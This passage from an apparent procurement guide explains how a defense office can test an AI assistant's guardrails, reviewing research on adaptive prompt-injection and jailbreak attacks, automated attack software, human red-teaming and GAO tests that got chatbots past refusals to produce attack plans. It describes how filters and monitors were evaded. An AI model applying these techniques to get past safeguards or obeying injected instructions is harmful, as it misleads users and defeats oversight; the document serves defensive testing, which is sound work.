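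The best result for a prompting defense was on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search attack's success from 75 to 47 percent. On Gemini it made almost no difference. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defenses add no robustness, which seems too strong for this one pairing. They expect that a bigger search budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since they ran the search only once per scenario and results varied a lot between runs.

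PIGuard was the only guardrail that lowered the search attack's success rate by more than 25 points on every model, but it also greatly reduced utility. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack's success rate was 81 percent with Protect AI's filter and 75 percent with no guardrail. The filter sometimes misclassified the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and deleted it, and the researchers left the affected goals out of its score. The two percentages therefore cover different scenarios, and the higher one doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker.

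### How far the results carry

The AgentDojo figures come from 80 scenarios involving chat, travel and office work. The researchers left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic. Each scenario counts for 1.25 percentage points, so the gap between 94 and 95 percent is not meaningful.

A buyer can't rank the twelve defenses by these results either, because the researchers used different attack methods and different measures of success. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a certain phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer. For Data Sentinel, the researchers measured how accurately the model did the wrong task.

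None of the twelve defenses is a limit enforced in code. The study deliberately excluded designs in which the model plans its tool calls before reading outside material, because in most of its scenarios injected text can't change an existing plan. The study therefore gives no reason to doubt an address check or a confirmation button.

Its base models date from 2025 or earlier, and a product on sale in late 2026 probably runs on a newer one, which may resist attacks better. Attackers can also use newer models to write their texts, so an office can assume that the percentages have changed but not that they have fallen.

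### Questions for the supplier

An office can send the supplier these questions before it spends anything on testing, and ask for the attack logs along with the answers.

1. Did the attackers revise their texts after seeing how the guardrail responded?
2. Did they design the attack for this guardrail, and has the same attack beaten any other?
3. How many queries, how much computing and how many working days did they have for each scenario, and what could they see?
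4. Could the developers of the model or the guardrail have trained on the test prompts?
5. On the same base model, how often did the same attacks succeed with the guardrail switched off?

A small query budget can make almost any product look secure. On GPT-5 Mini with no added guardrail, the search attack needed a median of 58 queries in the scenarios where it eventually succeeded. A tester who stopped each attack at 58 queries would have recorded a success rate of roughly 38 percent instead of 75 percent. With MELON added to the same model, the median was 110 queries.

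### Public prompts and new ones

Suppliers often test on public collections of attack prompts, which developers may also have used in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried to find out how much this matters by testing ten guard models, which are filters that judge whether a prompt is safe. The test used 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones created for the study.

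Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, judging 85.3 percent of the prompts correctly. It was right on 91.0 percent of the public prompts but 33.8 percent of the new ones. Young puts the margin of error for the 145 new prompts at about 8 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the drop.

Young suspects that the developers had trained on the public prompts. That may be right, but some of the drop would probably have appeared without such training, because the two sets differ in other ways. The new prompts include 47 that pose as research requests and 28 that pose as corporate business, and both disguises may be harder to detect. The public set also contains 500 ordinary harmless conversations, which a lenient filter gets right by letting them through, while all but ten of the new prompts are harmful.

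The cause matters less to a buyer than the size of the effect. Young used a fixed test, showing each prompt once and never revising it, and the best model still failed on about two thirds of the new prompts. An office that can't afford an adaptive attack can at least write its own 150 prompts. It should keep them secret from the supplier until the test is over, then replace them.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well their performance carries over to new prompts. By that standard, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best, with a gap of only 6.5 points between known and new prompts. A small gap is not enough by itself, because a model that does equally badly on both sets also has one. Granite-Guardian was also one of two models that sometimes wrote the harmful material instead of giving a verdict.

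### Attacks built for one guardrail

A supplier may answer the second question by saying that it did run an adaptive attack. The JBShield paper reports such a test. JBShield checks the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt for two signals, one for a harmful subject and one for a jailbreak. It blocks the prompt only if both are strong enough. The paper reports a success rate of 0 percent on Llama 3 8B for a version of GCG altered to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second.

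Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tried again on the same model. Their simpler changes to GCG didn't beat the defense consistently, so they went through three designs, each meant to fix the problems of the last. The final version suppresses the harmful-subject signal and the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse. It ignores the jailbreak signal because JBShield acts only when it detects both that signal and the harmful-subject one. The attack's success rate averaged 46.2 percent over five configurations and reached 53.4 percent in the best one. Against the version of JBShield that also tries to steer the model back to a refusal, it reached up to 30.7 percent. Recalibrating the defense with more examples didn't stop the attack.

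The attack needs access to the model's internals, so an outsider who sees only outputs couldn't run it directly. But the difference between 0 and 46 percent came from persistence, since both results came from much the same kind of attack on the same model. The office should therefore ask how many designs the attackers tried and what they changed after each failure, not only whether they ran an adaptive attack.

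The same caution applies to Derya and Sunar's proposed replacement, which checks the refusal pattern at several points in the model instead of one. Their best attack on it succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computing. That is a better result than JBShield's, and they attacked with full knowledge of the design. But they built both the defense and the attack, as JBShield's designers had.

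Circuit Breakers has failed under two very different attacks. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the strongest kind of attack from the original evaluation and raised its success rate to 100 percent on both published models. A supplier might fairly object that no real user could repeat this attack, because it alters the numbers that encode the input, which nobody can do through a chat window. Nasr and colleagues, however, reached 100 percent with ordinary text.

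### Two claims from 2026

Newer papers usually include adaptive attacks, but these are often general-purpose programs, so a buyer has to check exactly what the researchers ran.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that has a model grade each prompt from 0 to 100 for danger, and then again for harmlessness. The filter calculates each grade as an average of all possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, without waiting for the model to write a number. It then combines the two grades with equal weight and blocks the prompt if the result is above 50.

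On Llama 3 8B, six common attacks succeeded 9.98 percent of the time on average without a guardrail and 0.11 percent with SelfGrader. The researchers then ran three programs that rewrite their attacks in response to feedback, called TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming. Those averaged 51.33 percent against the bare model and 2.67 percent against SelfGrader. The filter wrongly blocked about 2 percent of harmless prompts, so it didn't get these results by refusing everything. (QGuard, another filter in the same comparison, stopped every attack and also blocked nearly every harmless prompt.)

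This is much better evidence than a score on a fixed set, but nobody designed those three programs to attack SelfGrader, and the researchers capped LLM-Fuzzer at 200 queries per target. They ran one attack aimed at the guardrail itself, a random search for a string of characters that would make the grading model answer "0". It never succeeded, but it hardly worked on weaker filters either. Plain jailbreak prompts got past Llama Guard, an older filter from Meta, and drew a harmful answer 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent when the string was attached. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the string added little.

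The attack also seems to have had the wrong target. A danger grade of 0 means that the prompt is safe, but a harmlessness grade of 0 means that it is extremely dangerous. If the string had driven both grades to 0, the combined score would have been 50, which is the blocking threshold. An attack fitted to SelfGrader would have to both lower the danger grade and raise the harmlessness grade. Until someone tries that, the 0 percent is better evidence that this attack was weak than that the filter is strong.

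SelfGrader's results also vary with the base model. On Vicuna 13B, an older model on which the filter has to use a coarser scale, jailbreak prompts collected from the internet still succeeded 25.1 percent of the time, down from 47.4 percent without the filter. On the recent Qwen3.5-9B, the six common attacks had an average success rate of 0.11 percent with no guardrail. The filter reduced that to zero, so a brochure quoting only the zero would overstate the filter's effect.

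The other claim concerns tool descriptions, the short texts describing what each of a model's tools does. An attacker who controls the description of a harmless tool, such as a weather service, can add an instruction to first send an email or a payment with another tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense called Tool-Guard. Before any tool runs, a model checks whether the call fits the user's task and whether details such as an account number come from the user or from earlier results. This checking model is never given the tool descriptions, so an attacker can't use them to influence the check. If a call fails, Tool-Guard separates that tool from the others and has the model plan the step again.

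Shi and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the design. They wrote three variants by hand that tried to justify the malicious step, and none succeeded against Tool-Guard. But even with no defense, these variants succeeded in only 6 to 9 percent of tasks, compared with 10 percent for the original attack, apparently because the added justifications diluted the malicious instruction. The researchers then used TAP and a similar program, PAIR, to rewrite the descriptions until they passed the two checks. Tool-Guard reduced PAIR's success rate from 15.45 percent of tasks to 2.06 percent, and TAP's from 13.40 percent to zero.

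AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so PAIR went from succeeding on 15 of them to succeeding on 2. The drop is real, but 15 tasks are few to base a claim on. The number is small because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini, which they report resisted the original attack better than most of the models they tried. Tool-Guard held the original attack to about 1.5 percent over five runs on GPT-4o, which is more vulnerable, and an adaptive attack on that model would have been a harder test. Of the two designs, Tool-Guard has the better reason to hold, because the hostile text never reaches the model that makes the decision. An office could reasonably shortlist either design on this evidence, but it couldn't treat 2.67 or 2.06 percent as the highest success rate an attacker would achieve.

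### What the staff assistant's supplier answers

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the supplier answers the office's questions by saying it took 50 attack texts from a public collection and tried each in 100 tasks. Nobody revised a text after it failed. With the guardrails switched off, 0.9 percent of the attacks succeeded.

Of the 5,000 attacks, 45 succeeded without the guardrails and 20 with them. The base model alone stopped 4,955, and the guardrails cut the number of successes by a little more than half. The office can keep the 50 texts to check later updates, but it still has no evidence on whether the product would meet the requirement. To find out, it asks the supplier for a test account that shows the filter's scores, so that its testers can build their own attacks.

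## Running automated adaptive attacks

Once the supplier provides the test account, the headquarters office's testers can attack the staff assistant. Software does most of the early work, repeating the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. If it succeeds in only three of the 80 scenarios, the assistant may be hard to attack, or the attack may be poor. The testers can't tell which from the count alone, so much of the procedure consists of checking the attack.

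### Two early tests

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first released in 2024. They used simple tools to attack the leading models of the time with 50 harmful requests. They wrote a prompt template, adapted it to some of the models, and appended a string of 25 tokens. Software then changed a few tokens at a time, keeping each change only if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. This search needed the model's scores but no gradients, and it ran for up to 10,000 steps with up to ten restarts.

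On Llama 2 7B, the template alone never worked, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a perfect defense. Adding the search raised the success rate to 50 percent of requests. The researchers then started the search on harder requests from strings that had worked on easier ones, and the rate rose to 100 percent.

The template and search succeeded only 12 percent of the time against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt format, a request followed by an odd string. They switched to a different format, which succeeded 90 percent of the time before any search and 100 percent with it. Anthropic's interface did not return scores for the Claude models of the day, but it let developers write the first words of the model's reply. An attack using this feature succeeded on every request for every version tested,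 although on Claude 2.1 the judge wrongly counted some failures as successes. No single method worked well on all the models. Testers should therefore list everything a product's interface allows before they choose an attack, because a feature added for developers' convenience may be the easiest to exploit.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) did similar work on prompt injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses, including filters, protective wording and extra training, on agents built from two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. In half of the 100 scenarios the attacker wanted the agent to take a single harmful action, and in the other half to fetch private data and send it out. The attackers could see the internals of the models and the defenses. Plain injections succeeded in 56 percent of scenarios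 on undefended Vicuna and 9 percent on undefended Llama, and the best defense cut the Vicuna figure to 12 percent. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded in more than half the scenarios against all eight.

The most useful comparison involves a filter that blocks text resembling gibberish. On Vicuna, strings optimized without regard to the filter succeeded in 24 percent of scenarios, and strings optimized to get past it succeeded in 76 percent. On Llama the figures were 22 and 61 percent. The study is a limited guide for buyers because few real attackers have full access, and the researchers measured neither combinations of defenses nor the effect on ordinary tasks. The 9 percent for undefended Llama also comes from plain injections, so subtracting it from the later figures doesn't show what a defense contributed.

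### The undefended baseline

Testers run the same adaptive attack on the model first with its guardrails off, then with them on. They can easily switch off a filter or delete protective wording. Guardrails added through extra training are part of the model, so the supplier has to provide the version from before that training. If the supplier refuses, testers can at least confirm that the attack works on a comparable open model.

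Testers also check that the assistant is able to do what the attacker wants. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gave their target model each attacker's task directly, as if the user had asked for it, and repeated this 50 times. They took the share of tasks the model completed at least once as a rough ceiling on the attack success rate, because an assistant that can't attach a file when an officer asks is unlikely to attach one for an outsider. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, resisted attack better than Alibaba's Qwen3 4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks. They suspect that some of its resistance was inability.

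### Choosing the search and its feedback

Next, the testers give the attacking software a description of the guardrails. For the staff assistant, this consists of the system prompt and an account of what the filter checks. This kind of description made the attack on MELON more successful.

The choice of search method depends on the testers' access to the model. Without the weights of the staff assistant's model, they can't calculate gradients, but they probably lose little. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG, which uses gradients, with TAP, in which one language model writes and revises the attack texts, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. On Qwen3 4B, whose internals they could see, GCG succeeded in 23 percent of trials and TAP in 45 percent. A TAP run took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG. When the researchers replaced GCG's gradients with random token changes on some of the scenarios,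 GCG did at least as well.

Testers need a search that queries the product itself, because they learn very little about the product if attack texts developed on an open model fail against it. Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3 4B and tried them on other models. The strings succeeded in 22 to 36 percent of trials on larger Qwen models but in less than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

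The model that writes the attacks also affects the success rate, especially when one text has to work whatever the user asks for. For such texts, replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 raised TAP's success rate on Qwen3 4B from 11 to 45 percent. When the attack writer knew the user's task, the same change raised it only from 37 to 45 percent. The office has to decide whether to tell the attack software the user's task. This is reasonable when an outsider could easily guess the task, such as summarizing the week's mail.

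*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) scores partial progress by awarding 0.4 for a call to the right tool and dividing the other 0.6 among details such as names and numbers. Testers of the staff assistant could give some credit when it opens the personnel file, more when it drafts a message, and the rest when the message goes to the outside address.

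The score should cover the whole attack. Zhan and colleagues optimized only the agent's first step, and on Vicuna their adapted attacks succeeded in 90 percent of the scenarios that needed one harmful action but in only 68 percent of those that needed two. A language model's scoring errors can misdirect the search, so testers should use the mail log to determine whether an attempt succeeded.

Some test accounts can also display the model's reasoning. In one comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, displaying it raised the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 27 to 39 percent.

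### Budget, restarts and stopping

The office's requirement allows 500 attempts per scenario but lets the testers decide how to divide them. Testers who run a single long search may get stuck early on a bad idea, and a very short search may end before they can develop a good one. Most therefore restart the search a few times from different texts. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues ran against GPT-5 succeeded in less than 5 percent of trials, but over four independent runs it broke 30 percent of the scenarios at least once.

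Attempts also differ in how much processor time they take. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that an attempt takes about 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time with their own program and 14.5 seconds with PIMiner, a competing program whose attack model writes about ten thousand tokens each time. The 40,000 attempts that the office allows across its 80 scenarios would therefore take about 7 hours with their program or about 160 hours with PIMiner. Both are far below the 2,000 hours in the requirement, so the testers can use an attack model that reasons at length. If they rent that model from a commercial provider, the limit on processor time won't limit what they spend, so the office should also set a spending limit.

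Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, object to large query budgets because a model's output varies randomly. With unlimited queries, even a well-trained model will eventually give a bad answer, and testers may mistake the result of repeated attempts for a flaw in the product. That is a good reason to fix the budget in advance, but it does little to justify limiting testers to one attempt. If an outsider can send an assistant 500 emails, a single success is enough to leak a file.

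The objection matters more when the supplier tries to fix the fault, because a text that works nearly every time is much easier to study than one that worked once by luck. Hofer and colleagues ran each finished text six times. The office's testers can do the same, and they shouldn't count these repeats against the budget, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The testers plot the share of scenarios broken against the number of attempts and continue until the curve flattens. The strongest attack by Kurakin and colleagues broke 66 percent of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries and 90 percent within 320, so a test that stopped at 150 would have understated the attack's success. If the staff assistant's curve is still rising at 500 attempts, the office should judge the product on the result at 500, as the requirement states. The testers can then continue and report later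 successes separately, to show what a more patient attacker would gain.

### Signs of a weak attack

The clearest sign that an automated attack is too weak to test a guardrail is that it also fails against the undefended model. If the software can't make the assistant forward a staff list with the guardrail off, its failure with the guardrail on isn't evidence that the guardrail works.

A curve that flattens almost immediately is also suspicious. The score may be zero for every text, or the attack model may have stopped producing new kinds of attack. Some searches start slowly, as the one against Data Sentinel did, so the testers should read the texts before giving up. If fifty texts in a row differ only in their greeting, the software has in effect tried only one attack.

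Reading the texts also shows where the attack model refused to write an attack. Many commercial models refuse even when the test is authorized. When Hofer and colleagues first used GPT-5 mini as the attack writer, 37 percent of the final texts were empty and another 10 percent were refusals. In some other cases, the model wrote a properly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. Changing the instructions and the scoring cut the combined share of empty texts and refusals from 47 to 23 percent. An automatic count would record all of these as successes for the guardrail. Testers should report them separately and switch to another attack model if there are many.

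### Stronger attack models in late 2026

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They wanted to know whether prompt injection was still a problem for the newest models. Their software assigns 16 agents to each scenario, in teams of two. Teammates exchange notes, and every agent can see the best texts found so far. Each team starts with a strategy, usually one that worked in earlier runs. Each agent may submit 20 texts, for a total of 320 queries per scenario.

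They tested this on 100 synthetic scenarios in which the attacker wants a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutor and the attacker wants the assistant to record a blood-pressure reading. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, for two different models running the attack.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
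|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Argon, Google's newest model, was a better attacker than Gemini 3.8 Flash against every model. But a newer attack model is not always stronger. On average, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash did nearly as well as 3.8 Flash. None of the three Flash models broke a single scenario on Argon within 150 queries, so a tester who had only those three might have recommended accepting Argon.

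The attack also improved when the software could learn from one scenario to the next. With a fixed list of strategies, Argon broke 66 percent of the scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries. When the list started empty and the software added each strategy that worked, Argon broke 95 percent. Andriushchenko and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they reused strings from easier requests. Real attackers also learn this way, so the office's testers should let the software reuse strategies that worked in earlier scenarios, and should probably start with the easier scenarios.

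The table doesn't predict how a deployed product would perform, because the researchers had switched off Google's filters and other protections outside the model. They also chose harmless goals, to test whether a model obeys stray instructions that show no sign of danger. The rates may therefore be a better guide to an attack that puts a wrong date in a summary than to one that mails out a personnel file, because a model might refuse the latter on other grounds.

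### How many techniques succeed

Damianakis and Psounis argue that testers should also count the different ways a product fails. They built their program, AutoPI, around a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, which they group into 34 techniques and six classes. Examples include false claims of authority, fictional framing and a change of language. AutoPI writes an injection for each of the 132 ways, then reworks those that fail, making at most 529 attempts per scenario.

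On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI broke 43 percent of AgentDojo's scenarios, and its successful texts covered 31 of the 34 techniques. When it spent the same number of attempts revising AgentDojo's own template, it broke 67 percent but covered only 20 techniques. Climbing the Hill, an attack model that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning, broke 84 percent with the same amount of compute, but more than 99 percent of its successful texts contained a claim of authority. A supplier who trained a filter on those texts might stop nearly all of them and report a large improvement, while many other techniques still worked.

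The two researchers support the argument with results from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attack in 60 percent of scenarios at 150 attempts, but in only 36 percent when the attackers had to use one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attack had evidently not made full use of that technique.

AutoPI's lead is less certain, because its developers also wrote the catalogue of techniques used to measure it. Across 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered about 23 techniques and PIMiner about 20. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the catalogue, PIMiner equaled or beat AutoPI across the full set of scenarios. Counting techniques is still useful to a program office, whichever attacker is best. The requirement is based on the number of scenarios lost, and the number of techniques helps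 the office judge whether one repair would recover them. AutoPI stopped at the first success, but testers who want a full count have to keep attacking scenarios they have already broken.

### Harder models or small budgets

Some tests from late 2026 broke far fewer scenarios than those of the year before. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, this time with Google's external protections on. An off-the-shelf attack from Prompt Siren, a public toolkit from Facebook Research, broke 2 of them. The researchers' own software, with GLM-5.3 as the attack model, broke 6 within 25 queries, though the difference of four scenarios could be due to chance. Damianakis and Psounis broke 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, and the three rival programs they tried each broke at most 5.

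One explanation is that newer models are harder to attack. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) found in *Learning to Inject* that fixed templates worked better on the older GPT-4o mini than on newer models, although their trained attacker still worked on the newer ones. The Haiku result also fits this explanation, since AgentDojo's template broke 4 of the 97 scenarios on the first attempt, and up to 528 further attempts per scenario broke only 2 more.

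The other explanation is that the attacks were too small or too weak. That is quite plausible for the 6 of 80, since 25 queries is a twentieth of what the headquarters office would allow. In the synthetic scenarios, the same attack model broke the same Gemini model in roughly nine of ten cases within 150 queries. The figure is approximate because two of the study's tables disagree slightly about another pairing. But in that test the outside protections were off and the attacker's goals were harmless, so Google's filters, or the model's tendency to refuse harmful actions, may explain the low count as much as the small budget does. The experiment can't separate these causes.

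Haiku faced many attempts, but AutoPI's attack model was the mid-sized Qwen3.6-35B, and the researchers never tried a stronger one. This matters because Argon, as a defender, lost no scenarios at first, but lost 13 percent when a better model ran the attack, then 34 percent with about twice the queries.

Newer models seem to resist weak attacks much better than 2025 models did. It is far less clear how well they resist strong ones, and neither count of 6 is a sound estimate of what a foreign intelligence service would achieve. A flat curve describes only one attacker against one product, so when the curve flattens, testers should change the attack model and resume testing before drawing conclusions about the guardrail.

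### Attacking the staff assistant

The headquarters office's testers plan for this by holding back half their attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that their software reaches the attacker's goal in 52 of the 80 scenarios with the guardrails off, so the attack clearly works. With the guardrails on, a mid-sized open model breaks 2 scenarios by the 90th attempt and no more by the 250th. The texts it writes are varied, and few are refusals. The testers then switch to the strongest attack model they can obtain and use the remaining 250 attempts on each of the other 78 scenarios. It breaks one at attempt 310 and another at attempt 470.

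That makes four scenarios, the most the requirement allows. The last success came too close to the end for the testers to conclude that the curve had flattened.

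## Running human red-team exercises

Software has broken four of the headquarters office's 80 scenarios, and a different attacker might break more. The office's next step is a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker with the owner's permission. A tester who writes an email, reads the result and thinks about it might make ten attempts in an hour, while software can make thousands. So the office has to use its testers for things that software does badly.

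### What people find that software misses

In an early study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people hold conversations with guarded models instead of sending a single message. They collected 537 successful jailbreaks containing 2,912 prompts, or about five messages each. On HarmBench requests, people succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defenses with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks.

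In that comparison, the people had several turns and the software had one, so some of the gap must come from the extra turns. Newer attack programs can also hold a conversation, and the models tested are long out of date. But the finding still matters for test design, because a filter that scores each message separately may not flag any of the five.

People can also combine different kinds of weaknesses. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates commercial models, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. The team found two ordinary software flaws and at first thought them useless because other protections blocked the attack. Adding a prompt injection got the team past those protections about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that an attacker could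 have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. A program that rewrites emails until a score rises would probably have missed this, because rewording an email doesn't reveal flaws in the software around the model. The team included specialists in computer security and AI agents, and it had studied the product's design before the release.

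Other discoveries depend on what the testers happen to know. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI products at a conference in Virginia, in an exercise run by the US standards agency NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, Meta's Llama gave out forbidden information in Russian, Marathi, Telugu and Gujarati. Software can translate an attack just as easily, but someone has to think of trying another language first. AutoPI, for instance, does so only because its developers put that in its catalogue.

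### Crowds of competitors and of clinicians

An organizer who can't hire the best attackers can invite many people and see who succeeds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition against 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules, for example by accessing data without permission or making an illicit payment.

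That is about 3 percent of attempts, which a supplier could make sound reassuring. The percentage depends heavily on who entered and how often they repeated themselves, so it is not a property of the agents. The researchers' follow-up is more informative. They ran the strongest attacks on 19 models, and nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Suppliers have since replaced those models and may have trained on the winning texts, which are now a fixed attack set.

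A defense office can't expose its mailbox to the public. It could run a competition on the supplier's commercial product, but the competitors would be attacking a system that lacks the office's tools and documents.

In the Pentagon's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming pilot, which the department announced in January 2025, more than 200 of its own clinicians and health analysts tested three language models in two medical uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. They produced more than 800 findings, which the department called potential vulnerabilities and biases.

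The clinicians who took part were well placed to find errors. A doctor will notice a missing allergy in a summary that an engineer may think reads well. Clinicians would also use such a system, so they ask realistic questions. But a missing allergy is a fault that can occur without an attacker. To test against a determined attacker, the department would have had to give participants a forbidden outcome to bring about, such as a changed dosage, and enough time to plant instructions in a referral letter and rewrite them after each failure. The total of 800 findings, about four per person, also can't be compared with a requirement. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether 800 is many, and the findings may range from a biased phrase to an error that could harm a patient.

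I think the pilot is good evidence about whether those models suited a clinic, but weak evidence about whether they would resist an attack.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to obtain plans for an attack in the United States from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They did not tell the companies about the test. They sought plans for a mass-casualty bombing from two of the chatbots, chosen at random, and plans for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two.

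All four chatbots triggered safeguards, including refusals, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (report GAO-27-108814, released on 18 November 2026) reports that this took less than 12 hours for each platform. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO did name the general techniques, including a gradual approach through small, harmless-looking requests, which also works well in long conversations.

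The investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged them largely viable. They also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Their more specific objections are useful to anyone designing an exercise.

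Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request. It objected that GAO had no baseline for how far someone could get without a chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed that a controlled comparison with web searches would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the work. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. The lack of a comparison weakens that claim, because GAO measured how long planning took with chatbots but not how long it would take without them.

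OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators added. That's fair, since MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them, though nobody outside the company has verified that result. OpenAI said three of the original responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, as seems likely, ChatGPT's failure rate was below 1 percent, yet the investigators still got the help they wanted.

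Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates accounts differently depending on their type, and that the paid US accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, a tester with a foreign account might have faced stricter safeguards.

GAO accepted several limits. It ran too few trials for statistical analysis, and it can't rank the chatbots because it tested them on different scenarios. It also assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed.

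GAO's investigators tested that spring's consumer versions of four products, not defense versions. Homeland Security News Wire lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The versions on GenAI.mil may refuse less, and their users can't sign up anonymously, so an office can't assume GAO's result applies to them. The tests do show that a few auditors needed less than two working days per product. An exercise that gives each person half an hour may miss what they would have found by the end of the day.

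### Announced or covert

GAO didn't tell the companies about the test, so they couldn't adjust their safeguards for it. GAO also learned how the companies reacted to hostile users. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake. Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

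An acceptance test can avoid most of these difficulties because the supplier has to cooperate. The supplier can explain an odd deletion within a day, and its engineers can use the testers' transcripts to repair the fault. So the main exercise should be announced and run on a version that the supplier agrees not to change until the exercise is over.

A small covert exercise is still worthwhile for one purpose, checking that the weekly log reviews work, because the authorized user's limit of 200 prompts depends on them. With the permission of whoever runs the network, the headquarters office can ask a trusted employee to spend a week typing forbidden requests and see whether anyone calls about them. If nobody does, the limit of 200 is too low.

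### Choosing testers and deciding what they know

For a product like the staff assistant, the team should include at least one person who has broken guarded models before and one who knows ordinary software security, since exploiting the flaws in ChatGPT Agent took both skills. It also needs someone who knows the office's work, because an outsider's best attack email looks like the office's routine mail, which a clerk can imitate more easily than a researcher can. If the likely attackers work in another language, someone on the team should be fluent in it. Nobody on the team should work for the supplier or stand to gain from the sale.

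The access levels in the requirement should determine what the testers know about the product. Testers playing the authorized user, for example, get an account and nothing else.

In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors, CyberScoop reported. A program office can ask for the same items. A model without guardrails is especially useful because a tester can develop an attack on it first, then work on getting the attack past the filter.

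### How wording steers the testers

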